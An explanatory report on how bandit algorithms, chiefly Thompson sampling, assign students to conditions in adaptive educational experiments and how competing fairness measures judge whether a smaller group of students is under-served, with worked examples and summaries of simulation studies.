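# How adaptive assignment can under-serve a minority group of students in educational experiments

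## How a bandit algorithm assigns students to conditions

A bandit algorithm repeatedly chooses among a fixed set of options whose value is unknown until they are tried. The name refers to the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit". A gambler in front of several machines has to split a limited number of coins between finding out which one pays best and playing the one that has paid best so far. Over the past decade or so, education researchers have used such algorithms in online courses and homework systems, where the options are versions of a lesson, hint or message and each new student corresponds to a coin. Researchers call these experiments adaptive because the results of earlier students change what later students are likely to get. Their appeal is that more students get the version that works. Whether that holds equally for students who belong to a small group within the class depends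 on how the algorithm makes each assignment.

### Uniform and adaptive assignment

*Getting too personal(ized)* (Li, Yee and colleagues, 2023), a simulation study of bandits in educational software, gives the example of a student who asks for a hint while doing her math homework. The software can show her a fully worked example, or it can give her the first step and ask her to find the second. Each kind of hint is a *condition* of the experiment (bandit papers say "arm" or "action"). The outcome, called the *reward*, is 1 if she completes the homework and 0 if she doesn't.

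Researchers usually compare the hints by *uniform assignment*, which gives every student either hint with probability one half throughout the experiment. An even split gives researchers the best chance of detecting a difference between two conditions. But about half the students get the worse hint, and new students keep getting it long after the data begin to favor the other one. Prihar, Sales and Heffernan (2023), in *A Bandit You Can Trust*, regard this as unfair to the students who miss out on a helpful version. A bandit algorithm still assigns students partly by chance, but it shifts the odds toward whichever condition has done better so far.

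In an introductory programming course in autumn 2021, Musabirov, Zavaleta Bernuy and colleagues (2024, *Opportunities for Adaptive Experiments to Enable Continuous Improvement in Computer Science Education*) ran uniform and bandit assignment side by side to test whether a prompt to explain one's answer helped students get the next multiple-choice question right. Under uniform assignment, 246 of 483 students went without the prompt, and 51% of them answered correctly, compared with 61% of those who saw it. The bandit assigned another 438 students and left only 76 of them (17.4%) without the prompt. The researchers had set it to assign the first 100 students evenly, so if about 50 of those went without the prompt, only about 26 of the remaining 338 did. The bandit gave the prompt to roughly 143 more students than an even split would have, but taking the ten-point difference at face value, that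 comes to only about 14 extra correct answers.

Assigning students with a bandit makes an experiment's statistical conclusions less reliable. Rafferty, Ying and Williams (2019), in *Statistical Consequences of using Multiarmed Bandits to Conduct Adaptive Educational Experiments*, simulated experiments just large enough for an even split to detect a real difference 80% of the time. With a bandit, the detection rate fell to 57% for success-or-failure outcomes, and it took twice as many students to bring it back to 79%. This happens because the bandit assigns few students to a condition that looks worse, and the small size of that group limits the precision of the comparison. When the two conditions were equally good, a standard test gave a false positive in 9.4% of the bandit experiments, compared with 5.0% of the even-split ones. The problem gets worse if students who arrive early differ from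 those who arrive late.

Bandit results are hard to analyze partly because ordinary tests assume independent assignments, whereas a bandit bases each assignment on earlier students' results. Statisticians have developed methods that address some of this problem, but Praharaj, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Bandit Simulation for Average Reward Inference*, still call valid inference about a bandit's performance an open challenge. Adaptive assignment does not always reduce certainty, however. With three conditions, an algorithm can stop assigning students to one that is clearly worse and use them to compare the other two. Musabirov, Reza and colleagues (2024), in *Platform-based Adaptive Experimental Research in Education*, list this as a case where adaptive assignment can raise the chance of identifying the best version.

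### Thompson sampling by hand

Both the programming course and the simulations of Rafferty and colleagues used Thompson sampling, which dates to a 1933 paper by William R. Thompson. For each condition, the algorithm keeps a probability distribution over the unknown success rate. The distribution's curve is higher over rates that fit the data better. For success-or-failure outcomes, a convenient choice is the Beta distribution, written Beta(*s*, *f*). It usually starts at Beta(1, 1), which is flat, meaning that every success rate between 0 and 1 is equally plausible. Each success adds 1 to *s* and each failure adds 1 to *f*. The mean is *s*/(*s* + *f*), and the curve narrows as the counts grow. For example, a condition that started at Beta(1, 1) and has had four successes and six failures is now at Beta(5, 7), with a mean of 0.417.

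Each new student then sets off the same routine:

1. Draw one number at random from each condition's Beta distribution.
2. Give the student the condition with the higher number.
3. Observe the reward, and add 1 to *s* or *f* for that condition only.

The table follows six students through the hint experiment. The draws and the outcomes are invented; everything else is arithmetic.

| Student | Worked example | First step | Chance of getting the first step | Numbers drawn (worked example, first step) | Hint shown | Homework completed? |
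|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Beta(1, 1) | Beta(1, 1) | 50% | 0.62, 0.35 | Worked example | Yes |
| 2 | Beta(2, 1) | Beta(1, 1) | 33% | 0.71, 0.44 | Worked example | No |
| 3 | Beta(2, 2) | Beta(1, 1) | 50% | 0.48, 0.83 | First step | Yes |
| 4 | Beta(2, 2) | Beta(2, 1) | 70% | 0.39, 0.77 | First step | Yes |
| 5 | Beta(2, 2) | Beta(3, 1) | 80% | 0.74, 0.66 | Worked example | No |
| 6 | Beta(2, 3) | Beta(3, 1) | 89% | 0.31, 0.69 | First step | Yes |

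The fourth column is the probability that the first-step draw is higher. For student 4, the first-step draw comes from Beta(2, 1) and the worked example's draw comes from Beta(2, 2). A draw from Beta(2, 1) falls below a value *x* with probability *x*², and the average of *x*² under Beta(2, 2) is 0.3, so the first-step draw is higher with probability 1 − 0.3 = 0.70. In general, Thompson sampling assigns a student to each condition with exactly the probability that the condition is the best one, given the data so far and the starting curves.

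Student 5 was assigned the worked example because it happened to produce the higher draw, even though the first step looked better at that point, with a mean of 0.75 against 0.50. Assigning a condition that currently looks worse than another, and so learning about it, is called *exploration*. Nobody has to schedule exploration, because it results from the width of the curves and becomes rarer as they narrow.

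After student 6, the curves are Beta(2, 3) for the worked example and Beta(4, 1) for the first step, and the seventh student has a 93% chance of getting the first step. The algorithm strongly favors the first step on little evidence, three successes out of three against one out of three. A conventional test (Fisher's exact test) would give a p-value of 0.4. Later results can reverse this preference. If the seventh student gets the first step and fails to finish, the eighth student's chance of getting it drops to 83%. But the curve for the worked example won't change until another student gets a worked example, so a condition with bad early luck recovers slowly.

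This also happens in real courses. In *Using Adaptive Experiments to Rapidly Help Students*, Zavaleta-Bernuy, Zheng and colleagues (2022) tested four homework-reminder emails whose click rates were within two percentage points of each other. In the second and third weeks, the algorithm still sent one version to far more students than the others, and the favored version changed between those weeks. This didn't harm the students because the emails were about equally good.

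Designers can limit how quickly the algorithm favors one condition. They can begin with a burn-in period, such as the even split for the first hundred students in the programming course. They can also update the curves in batches, as that course did every ten students, so that a single result has less influence. A third option is to change the starting curve. In simulations by Rafferty and colleagues, an optimistic start such as Beta(1.5, 0.5) made early assignment more even, because the first few results usually lowered the estimate for whichever condition produced them. The experiments then detected a real difference 68% of the time, compared with 62% for a neutral start, and the students' average reward fell only slightly.

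### Gap, regret and horizon

Suppose 40% of students would complete the homework after a worked example and 60% after getting the first step. The difference, 0.2, is the *gap*. If different groups of students respond differently to the hints, each group has a gap of its own. The *horizon*, *T*, is the total number of students the algorithm will assign. *Regret* measures what the students lose because the algorithm had to learn on them. Write *a*\* for the best condition, *aₜ* for the condition that student *t* received, and *X* for the reward. Expected regret is then

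E[ Σₜ ( *X*(*a*\*, *t*) − *X*(*aₜ*, *t*) ) ], summed over students *t* = 1 to *T*.

If there are two conditions and the gap between their homework completion rates is the same for every student, the expected loss is that gap times the expected number of students in the worse condition. With a gap of 0.2 and 250 students, uniform assignment puts 125 in the worse condition, which means 0.2 × 125 = 25 fewer completed homeworks than if every student had the better condition. A bandit that put only 50 students in the worse condition would reduce the loss to 10.

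Under uniform assignment, regret grows in proportion to the horizon. Under Thompson sampling, it has been proven to grow roughly with the logarithm of the horizon, which is close to the best any algorithm can achieve. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 students therefore adds about as much regret as going from 100 to 1,000. However, this guarantee applies only in the long run, and a course may well end too early for it to hold.

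Song, Musabirov and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Experiments Under Data Sparse Settings*, simulated 1,000 students and ten conditions, nine with a success rate of 0.5 and one with 0.6. The average success rate was 0.510 under uniform assignment and 0.535 under Thompson sampling, which implies that Thompson sampling gave only about 35% of students the best condition. When the best condition had a success rate of 0.7, the average under Thompson sampling rose to 0.638, which implies that about 69% of students got the best condition. A narrower gap is harder to detect, although each misassigned student loses less. With only 30 students and many conditions, Thompson sampling had little or no advantage over uniform assignment.

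### Adding student characteristics

The algorithm in the table is a *non-contextual bandit*. It keeps one curve per condition for all students together, so it can only learn which hint works better on average. But a student who knows the prerequisite skills well may do well with only the first step, while a student who doesn't may need the whole example. A *contextual bandit* uses such characteristics and can learn to give different hints to different students.

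The contextual form of Thompson sampling that Li and colleagues used replaces the Beta curves with Bayesian logistic regression. A logistic regression predicts a student's chance of success under a condition by adding up the weights that apply to that student and converting the sum *z* into a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which gives 0.5 when *z* is 0 and approaches 1 as *z* grows. The Bayesian version keeps a bell curve for each weight instead of a single best estimate, and the curve narrows as data accumulate. For each new student, the algorithm draws a value for each weight from its curve, uses those values to compute the chance of success under each condition, and assigns the condition with the highest chance.

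Suppose each hint has a general weight and separate weights for students with strong and weak prerequisites. A student with weak prerequisites asks for a hint. For the worked example, the algorithm randomly draws 0.3 for the general weight and 0.5 for the "weak" weight. Their sum is 0.8, which corresponds to a predicted success rate of 0.69. For the first step, it draws 0.4 and −0.6, which sum to −0.2 and give a predicted rate of 0.45. The algorithm therefore gives her the worked example. It then uses her result to update the general and "weak" weights for the worked example, but does not change the "strong" weight, which was not used in the prediction.

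The designer has to choose the characteristics beforehand. An algorithm can learn from the data that a characteristic makes no difference, but it can't learn anything about one the designer left out. This is a reason to include more characteristics, but adding them can slow the algorithm's learning. According to Li and colleagues, the known bound on the regret of contextual Thompson sampling grows with the square of the number of characteristics. Song and colleagues consider contextual bandits often impractical at small scale for this sort of reason, and note that non-contextual ones remain common in adaptive educational systems.

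### Where these experiments run, and at what size

Enrollment sets the horizon in a university course. Song and colleagues use a statistics course of 239 students as an example and treat 1,000 as a realistic upper bound, while Li and colleagues simulated horizons of 50, 250 and 1,000. In one of the larger efforts, Musabirov and colleagues ran a pilot and five replications through the Open Learning Initiative, a provider of online courseware at Carnegie Mellon University. The courses, at five institutions, enrolled 2,295 students in all, or fewer than 500 per course on average.

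ASSISTments, a platform on which mostly middle-school students do math assignments, allows larger experiments. *Exploring Common Trends in Online Educational Experiments* pools 50 experiments from the platform, with 30,408 students and 50,752 participations, or about 1,000 participations per experiment. These were ordinary randomized experiments, the kind that the platform's research tool, E-TRIALS, is meant to support (Sales, Heffernan and colleagues, 2025). ASSISTments has also hosted adaptive experiments. For example, Prihar and colleagues tested a contextual bandit with 3,602 students over three months.

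Adaptive assignment is still uncommon in education, but several platforms now have the software for it. Adaptive Experiments' *EASI System Architecture* shows a bandit engine connected to the Open Learning Initiative's platform and to MATHia, a math tutor from Carnegie Learning. Bandits also pick exercises for individual learners, a related task that doesn't compare teaching conditions. In *Challenges and Solutions for Bandits in the Wild*, Lebedeva, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) used Thompson sampling to choose quiz questions in a 25-day trial with 713 registered participants at a German university. On a larger scale, *Learning to Optimize Feedback for One Million Students* (2025) describes bandit policies trained on logs from the CK-12 tutoring system.

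A bandit on a large platform can still have a short horizon. From November 2021 to January 2022, Prihar, Haim and colleagues used either Thompson sampling or random choice to select which hint or explanation ASSISTments would offer (*Automatic Interpretable Personalized Learning*, 2022). The bandit handled 50,379 requests and random choice handled 49,740. When a result was available for the next problem, students got that problem right 33.4% of the time under the bandit and 33.1% under random choice. Most hints and explanations applied to only one problem each, so the requests were split among many small experiments, each with its own Beta curves and short horizon. That may explain much of the disappointing result, though hints of nearly equal quality would also have produced it.

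## What it means for a group to be under-served

A bandit can raise the average success rate of a class while giving most of the bad assignments to one group of students. Total regret doesn't show this because it adds up the regret for all students. To judge whether a small group did badly, a researcher has to choose a measure to calculate separately for each group and a baseline to compare it with. The choice of measure matters because reasonable measures can rank the same two groups in opposite orders.

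### Measures that disagree

Suppose 250 students ask for a hint, 200 from a majority group and 50 from a minority group. The first-step hint works better than the worked example in both groups. The success rates and assignments in the table are invented.

| | Majority | Minority | Who is worse off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 200 | 50 | |
| Success rate with the worked example | 40% | 70% | |
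| Success rate with the first step | 60% | 85% | |
| Gap | 0.20 | 0.15 | |
| Students who got the worked example | 40 | 20 | |
| Optimal-assignment rate | 80% | 60% | Minority |
| Group regret | 8 | 3 | Majority |
| Regret per student | 0.04 | 0.06 | Minority |
| Mean reward | 0.56 | 0.79 | Majority |

The *optimal-assignment rate* is the share of a group's students who receive the condition that is best for that group. If group *g* has *n*(*g*) students and *b*(*g*) of them get its best condition, the rate is

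*O*(*g*) = *b*(*g*) / *n*(*g*).

Li and colleagues use this as their main measure. It counts every wrong assignment equally, whether the student misses a hint that would have raised her chance of success by one percentage point or by thirty.

*Group regret* weights each wrong assignment by its cost. Baek and Farias (2021), in *Fair Exploration via Axiomatic Bargaining*, define it as the part of the total regret that falls on one group:

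*R*(*g*) = E[ Σₜ 1(*gₜ* = *g*) × ( *μ*(*g*, *a*\*) − *μ*(*g*, *aₜ*) ) ].

Here 1(*gₜ* = *g*) is 1 if student *t* belongs to group *g* and 0 otherwise, *μ* is the group's success rate under a condition, and *a*\* is the group's best condition. With two conditions, this equals, as with total regret, the gap between the group's two success rates times the number of its students in the worse condition. The majority loses 0.20 × 40 = 8 homeworks and the minority loses 0.15 × 20 = 3. The majority loses more in total mainly because it has four times as many students.

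Some designs aim to minimize the largest group regret. In *Collaborative Min-Max Regret in Grouped Multi-Armed Bandits* (Blanchard and Goyal, 2025), every group makes one choice per round, so the groups' total regrets are comparable. In a class with one large and one small group, the large group would usually have the larger total, so the same objective would usually target that group's regret.

Dividing by the number of students removes the effect of size. With two conditions, *regret per student* is

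*R*(*g*) / *n*(*g*) = gap × (1 − *O*(*g*)).

The minority is worse off by this measure, with a regret of 0.06 per student against the majority's 0.04. But that result depends on the size of the minority's gap. If the worked example had worked for 80% of minority students instead of 70%, the gap would have been 0.05 and the minority's regret per student 0.02, half the majority's, even if its optimal-assignment rate had stayed at 60%.

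The *difference in mean reward* compares how often the two groups succeed. Huang, Labille and colleagues (2020), in *Achieving User-Side Fairness in Contextual Bandits*, average the rewards of the students in each group and call a system unfair if

| E[*r̄*(*g*)] − E[*r̄*(*h*)] | > *τ*,

where *r̄* is a group's mean reward, *g* and *h* are the two groups and *τ* is the difference that the designer will tolerate. (Their algorithm, Fair-LinUCB, tries to keep this difference small.) The trouble is that mean reward mixes the quality of the assignments with differences that existed before the experiment. A group's mean reward equals its success rate under its best condition minus its regret per student. The difference in the example is therefore (0.85 − 0.60) − (0.06 − 0.04) = 0.23. If every student had received the first step, the difference would have been 0.25, so perfect assignment would have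 made the groups less equal.

Mean reward is still useful because schools care about achievement gaps. *Algorithmic Fairness in Education* (Kizilcec and Lee, 2020) distinguishes innovations that close a gap, leave it constant or widen it. It calls an equal benefit for both groups *equality* and a larger benefit for the group with lower outcomes *equity*. Uniform assignment would have produced mean rewards of 0.50 for the majority and 0.775 for the minority. The bandit raised these by 0.06 and 0.015 respectively, which narrowed the gap, so it promoted equity in this sense even though it gave the minority worse assignments. The optimal-assignment rate and regret per student are better guides to whether the algorithm served a group badly, and both are worth reporting.

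The *balanced success rate* summarizes the whole class. It is the plain average of the groups' rates, which for two groups and the optimal-assignment rate means

*B* = ( *O*(majority) + *O*(minority) ) / 2.

In the example, the balanced rate *B* is 70%, while the overall rate is 190/250 = 76%. Giving the first step to ten more students would raise the overall rate to 80%, whichever group they came from. The balanced rate would rise to 72.5% if they came from the majority and to 80% if they came from the minority. Li and colleagues needed the balanced rate because, as the minority shrank, the overall rate of their contextual bandit rose slightly even though the minority's own rate fell. The overall rate rose because fewer students were in the badly served group.

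Weighting by group size can hide even a complete failure. Gan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness-Aware Design for Contextual Experiments*, seek the best treatment for each subgroup and limit the chance of error with the condition

Σ *p*(*g*) × P(wrong treatment chosen for *g*) ≤ *δ*,

where *p*(*g*) is the subgroup's share of the population. If *δ* is 0.05, an experiment that always chose the wrong treatment for a subgroup of 4% could still meet this condition.

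All of these measures are averages, and Kizilcec and Lee warn that group averages can hide differences in spread. An expected optimal-assignment rate of 60% could mean about 60% in every run of the experiment, or 90% in half the runs and 30% in the other half. The second case is a much greater risk for a class that takes part only once.

### Worse off than what?

An optimal-assignment rate of 60% doesn't show by itself that the algorithm harmed the minority. Suppose the bandit in the example was contextual and used group membership. The minority's 60% could then be set against at least four other rates, again invented:

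| Comparison | Optimal-assignment rate | The minority's 60% is |
|---|---|---|
| Minority under uniform assignment | 50% | 10 points higher |
| Minority under the same algorithm, run on the minority alone | 55% | 5 points higher |
| Majority under the same algorithm | 80% | 20 points lower |
| Minority under a non-contextual bandit | 84% | 24 points lower |

Uniform assignment is the natural comparison when deciding whether to run an adaptive experiment. In the example, it would have put 25 minority students in the worse condition, compared with 20 under the bandit, so the bandit reduced the group's expected loss by 0.75 homeworks. When Li and colleagues simulated bandits on data from real students, both kinds of bandit beat uniform assignment for almost all groups.

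If a designer has already chosen adaptive assignment and is deciding only whether the algorithm should use group membership, the relevant alternative is a non-contextual bandit, which ignores it. Here that bandit would have served the minority better, because both groups need the same hint and it could have learned from the pooled data of all 250 students. If the groups needed different hints, it could easily have served the minority worse.

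Running the same algorithm on the minority with and without the majority present isolates the majority's effect. Raghavan, Slivkins and colleagues (2018) make this comparison in *The Externalities of Exploration and How Data Diversity Helps Exploitation*. They call the regret that falls on the minority *minority regret*, and they prove that the majority's presence can increase or decrease it. Both results are for the same students, so group size doesn't distort the comparison.

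Baek and Farias make a similar comparison, but let each group use the best possible algorithm when it learns alone. A group's gain from sharing data is then its regret alone minus its regret in the shared system. They computed these regrets for warfarin, a blood thinner whose right dose varies greatly between patients, using records of 5,700 patients. For three racial groups, labeled A, B and C, long-run regret when learning alone was 25.6, 74.8 and 78.6 (relative to the logarithm of the horizon). In a shared system that minimized total regret, it was 1.9, 5.6 and 71.1. Sharing helped every group, but it reduced regret by more than 90% for groups A and B and by only about 10% for group C. Checking only whether sharing hurt any group would miss this disparity.

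Comparing the minority with the majority raises the question of equal treatment. It is a separate matter from whether the minority benefits, and Wei, Ma and Wang (2023), in *Fair Adaptive Experiments*, keep the two apart. They consider experiments with a treatment and a control. If *e*(*g*) is a group's probability of getting the treatment, their *welfare constraint* requires *e*(*g*) to be at least one half when the treatment helps the group and at most one half when it harms the group. Their *envy-freeness constraint* limits the difference between any two groups:

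| *e*(*g*) − *e*(*h*) | ≤ *c*.

If the first step is the treatment, probabilities of 80% and 60% would satisfy the welfare constraint but violate envy-freeness for any *c* below 0.2.

This form of envy-freeness concerns equal chances of getting the *same* condition, which is good only if that condition suits both groups. Suppose the first step is best for the majority, the worked example is best for the minority, and *c* is 0.1. The welfare constraint then allows the minority at most a 50% chance of the first step, so envy-freeness allows the majority at most 60%. The two groups' chances of getting their own best hint can't average more than 55%. Comparing optimal-assignment rates makes more sense here, because each rate refers to the group's own best condition.

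A group can be worse off than the majority and still better off than under a coin flip, because a bandit starts near even odds and shifts toward the condition that looks better as evidence accumulates. A contextual bandit that learns about each group mostly from that group's own results has much more data on a group of 200 than on a group of 50. By the end of the course, it may give the majority the better hint nine times out of ten, but the minority only seven times out of ten. Over the whole course, both groups get the better hint more than 50% of the time, and the minority lags because the algorithm is still learning about it. A group falls below 50% only if the algorithm favors the wrong condition for that group. This can happen because early results are misleading by chance, or because the algorithm applies to the minority what it has learned from students with different needs.

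These two outcomes call for different responses. Returning to uniform assignment, as in an ordinary randomized experiment, would help a minority that does worse under adaptive assignment than it would under uniform assignment, but it would take away the gains of a minority that has benefited from adaptive assignment and only lags behind the majority.

### Three meanings of "minority"

A "minority" group can mean one with few members, one that the law or society considers in need of protection, or one with low achievement. People discussing fairness often switch between these meanings, partly because the same students sometimes, but not always, fit all three.

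Kizilcec and Lee list the characteristics that define protected groups in countries such as the United States and the United Kingdom, including age, sex, race, religion, nationality and disability. These definitions don't depend on a group's size, so women are a protected group even in a course where they are most of the students. Researchers can add groups that matter for a particular technology, and Kizilcec and Lee cite studies that compared urban with rural students and fast with slow learners. They advise specifying the groups in advance, which is good advice for adaptive experiments too, because anyone who searches through enough groups afterwards will find one that did badly by chance.

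American law also distinguishes *disparate treatment*, such as a rule that uses race directly, from *disparate impact*, where a neutral rule has unequal effects. A non-contextual bandit does not use group membership, but its assignments can still have a disparate impact if a protected group needs a different hint from everyone else.

The smallest group of students in a bandit experiment can be the strongest one. In one ASSISTments problem set that Li and colleagues examined, only 38 of the 320 students (11.9%) came from the highest quarter by earlier performance, while 113 (35.3%) came from the lowest. The experiment varied the help that students received after a wrong answer, so students who made no mistakes never entered it. Low achievement is a separate and common concern with adaptive teaching software. *Equity and Artificial Intelligence in Education* (2021) uses the term *rich get richer*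 for the frequent finding that students who already know more also benefit more from such systems.

Papers on bandits differ in how they distinguish groups. Raghavan and colleagues use "minority" to mean the smaller group, which makes up 5% of users in their main example. Huang and colleagues refer to a "privileged" and a "protected" group without mentioning size. Baek and Farias define the most disadvantaged group as the one whose best available option yields the lowest reward, even if that group is the largest.

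In this report, a *minority group* is the group with fewer students in the experiment, whether or not it is socially disadvantaged or low-performing. Group size matters most to how a bandit works because it determines how many results the algorithm receives from each group. How serious a loss is remains a separate judgment, and many people would worry more about a loss of 0.06 per student in a group with a history of exclusion than about the same loss among the strongest students in the class.

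### Fairness to students and fairness to the options

Much of the research on fair bandits aims for fairness to the options rather than to the people who receive them. Huang and colleagues illustrate the difference with two ninth-graders, Alice and Bob, who have the same grade average. A system recommends a video with a female speaker to Alice and one with a male speaker to Bob. The system is fair to the options if it recommends the two kinds of video about equally often, but girls could still learn less than boys. Fairness to the students concerns what they gain from watching, which in the example is 0.60 for Alice and 0.80 for Bob.

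The focus on options makes sense when the options are people. Joseph, Kearns and colleagues (2016), in *Fairness in Learning*, began this line of research with cases such as loans and college admission. In each round, one applicant from each of several populations comes forward, and the algorithm chooses among them. Each applicant is an arm, and the reward might be repayment of the loan. Their rule is *meritocratic*: the algorithm must never favor a worse applicant over a better one. Formally, an algorithm is *δ-fair* if, with probability at least 1 − *δ*, the following holds in every round and for every pair of applicants *j* and *k*:

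*π*(*j*) > *π*(*k*) only if *f*(*j*) > *f*(*k*),

where *π* is the probability of being chosen and *f* is the applicant's true expected reward. The rule doesn't require equal numbers of loans for each population. If one population's applicants are less likely to repay on average, it may get fewer loans, as long as no individual loses out to someone less qualified.

An algorithm that knew every applicant's quality could satisfy this rule and still always choose the best. An algorithm that has to learn their quality must give two applicants equal chances until the evidence separates them, because favoring either one might favor the worse. Joseph and colleagues prove that this slows learning. In the simplest setting with *k* options, an ordinary bandit needs a number of rounds proportional to *k* before it clearly improves on random choice, while a fair one needs a number proportional to *k*³.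 With ten times as many options, the ordinary bandit needs ten times as many rounds and the fair one needs a thousand times as many. The effect can be much smaller in other settings. *Attack-Resistant Uniform Fairness for Linear and Smooth Contextual Bandits* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) shows that when reward is a linear function of the applicant's characteristics, a strict version of the rule raises the best achievable growth of regret from log *T* to log² *T*.

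In homework help, the meritocratic rule prevents an algorithm from favoring a worse hint over a better one. Suppose the first step works for 60% of the majority and 40% of the minority, the worked example works for 40% of the majority and 60% of the minority, and the minority is 10% of the class. A non-contextual algorithm compares only the average success rates, which are 58% for the first step and 42% for the worked example. It can follow the rule and still give everyone the first step, so that no minority students get the hint more likely to help them.

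The contextual version of the rule is more useful. It compares the hints for each student, so with two hints it guarantees (with high probability) that every student has at least a 50% chance of getting the better one. This amounts to Wei and colleagues' welfare constraint. But it would still allow an algorithm to give the better hint to 95% of the majority and 50% of the minority, because it doesn't compare students with each other.

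Other rules set a minimum selection rate. *Fair Contextual Multi-Armed Bandits* (Chen, Modi and colleagues, 2019) uses the example of a factory robot that assigns tasks to workers. The robot must choose each worker with probability at least *v*, averaged over the kinds of task. This doesn't reduce performance if each worker is the best at enough of the tasks. In one set of simulations, where 10% of the tasks were of a second kind, performance began to fall once *v* exceeded 0.1, because the robot then had to give some workers tasks that others did better.

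Applied to hints instead of workers, such a rule can work directly against a minority. In the table's example, suppose each hint must reach at least 20% of the students. The worked example is the worse hint for both groups, but the rule requires that 50 students receive it. A contextual bandit that had learned the success rates would give it to the students who lose least. Giving it to 50 majority students loses 0.20 × 50 = 10 homeworks, while giving it to all 50 minority students loses 0.15 × 50 = 7.5. The algorithm would therefore satisfy the rule by giving the worse hint to the entire minority.

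Gan and colleagues avoid this by setting a minimum assignment probability for each treatment within each subgroup, so the algorithm keeps collecting evidence about every treatment for every subgroup. However, the minimum also applies to the worse treatment. With two treatments and a minimum of 10%, at most 90% of a subgroup can be expected to get the better one, however strong the evidence for it.

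*Group Fairness in Bandit Arm Selection* (Schumann, Lang and colleagues, 2020) applies fairness to groups of options. Its example is a lender choosing one of four applicants: a younger and an older woman, and a younger and an older man. Under *equal group probability*, the lender is as likely to choose a woman as a man. Under *proportional parity*, each group's chance of being chosen matches its share of the applicants. These rules address a problem in lending, where early repayment data may understate how reliable one group is. In the hint experiment, every student who asks for a hint gets one. A group that makes up 20% of those students therefore receives 20% of the hints, so proportional parity would hold even if the algorithm gave everyone in the group the worse hint.

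The underlying difference is scarcity, as Raghavan and colleagues point out. A loan that goes to one applicant is not available to another, and being chosen is itself the benefit. Baek and Farias add that a lender wants repayment while an applicant wants a loan, whereas a hint algorithm is designed to get the homework finished, which is also what the student wants. Selection rules would fit an educational experiment that rationed its conditions, such as one with human tutors for only 20 of its 250 students. Software can show the better hint to any number of students, so the minority can lose without anyone else gaining.

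## When the algorithm ignores group membership

A non-contextual bandit pools all students' results, so its estimate for each hint is an average across groups, usually weighted toward the larger one. If two groups need different hints, we can predict with simple arithmetic which hint the bandit will end up favoring and which group will get the wrong one.

### The pooled comparison

Call the condition that is better for the majority A and the one that is better for the minority B. Let *d*₁ be the majority's gap, *d*₂ the minority's gap and *p* the minority's share of the students. Because the bandit ignores group membership, the students in A and the students in B include the same proportion of minority students on average. The pooled success rates therefore differ by

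rate(A) − rate(B) = (1 − *p*) × *d*₁ − *p* × *d*₂,

which is positive when

*p* < *d*₁ / (*d*₁ + *d*₂).

Given enough students, the bandit settles on A if the minority's share is below this threshold and on B if it is above. The groups' baseline success rates cancel out, so they don't affect the choice.

If the gaps are equal, the threshold is one half and the smaller group always loses. Suppose A works for 60% of the majority and 40% of the minority, and B does the reverse. The bandit then faces these pooled rates:

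| Minority share | Pooled rate, A | Pooled rate, B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.16 |
| 20% | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.12 |
| 30% | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.08 |
| 40% | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.04 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

With a 10% minority, A looks clearly better, and the bandit soon assigns it to nearly everyone. With a 40% minority, the bandit still favors A eventually, but the difference is so small that many courses would end before the bandit detected it. At 50%, neither condition is better overall, so each group gets its better condition half the time on average, although in any single course chance early results can shift assignments toward the condition that works better for one group.

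The formula assumes that the mix of groups stays the same throughout the experiment. Li and colleagues point out that struggling students may finish their homework later than others. If most of the minority's results arrive late, the early comparison is based almost entirely on the majority. This can give A a lead even if the minority's share of the whole class is above the threshold.

### When the small group outweighs the large one

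A small group can determine which hint the bandit chooses if the gap between the hints' success rates is large enough in that group. Suppose the first-step hint works for 65% of the majority and 20% of the minority, while the worked example works for 60% and 80%. The gaps are 0.05 and 0.60, so the worked example has the higher pooled success rate when the minority makes up more than 0.05/0.65, or about 7.7%, of the class. In a class of 250 with 50 minority students, the pooled rates are 56% for the first step and 64% for the worked example, and the bandit settles on the worked example. All students then get the hint that is better for the 50 minority students but worse for the 200 majority students.

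If the bandit must give everybody the same hint, the worked example is the best choice. If all 250 students got it, 160 would be expected to finish the homework, compared with 140 if they all got the first step. Giving each group its own best hint would raise the expected number to 170. The 10 additional students would all be in the majority, but each majority student's chance of finishing would rise by only five percentage points.

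If the minority is only 5% of the class and the success rates stay the same, the pooled rates become 62.8% for the first step and 61% for the worked example, so the first step wins. Compared with the worked example, the first step lowers the minority's success rate by 60 percentage points and raises the majority's by five. The bandit's choice depends on the total gains and losses across both groups, so a severe loss has little effect if few students suffer it.

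### The simulated classes

Li and colleagues tested how group size affects both kinds of bandit in simulated classes. The software chose between two conditions for each student, using Thompson sampling and updating after every result. Each student had a fixed probability of belonging to the minority, which the researchers set at 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% or 50%. The classes had 50, 250 or 1,000 students, with most of the analysis at 250, and the researchers repeated each simulation 1,000 times. (In a separate set of simulations, they kept the groups equal and varied the number of student characteristics from one to ten.)

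They compared three scenarios. In the *no-effect scenario*, group membership changes nothing. In the *shared-best scenario*, it changes the success rates, but the same condition is best for everyone. In the *split-best scenario*, each group has a different best condition. The original names are baseline, universal optimal action and personalized optimal action. The shared-best scenario has four variants:

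| Scenario | Majority, A | Majority, B | Minority, A | Minority, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No-effect | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Shared-best 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Shared-best 2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Shared-best 3 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Shared-best 4 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Split-best | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

The first variant could represent a difference in prior knowledge that raises success equally under both conditions. In the second, the characteristic increases the benefit of A. The minority's success rate is at least as high as the majority's in all four, so these simulations don't cover a small group that is also struggling.

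In the split-best scenario with 250 students, the non-contextual bandit gave a small minority its best condition only 15% of the time. When the groups were equal in size, the figure was about 50%, as expected from the pooled rates.

A non-contextual bandit gives every student the same odds of getting each condition, so if minority students have a 15% chance of getting their best condition, majority students have about an 85% chance of getting theirs. In a class of 250 with a 10% minority, about 4 of the 25 minority students would get their best condition, compared with 12 or 13 under uniform assignment. Their average success rate would fall from 50% to 43%, a loss of about two successes, while the majority's would rise from 50% to 57%, a gain of about 16.

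The overall optimal-assignment rate in this class would be 78%, but the balanced rate would be only 50%. The balanced rate would not change however much the bandit learned, because every shift toward A raises one group's optimal-assignment rate by as much as it lowers the other's.

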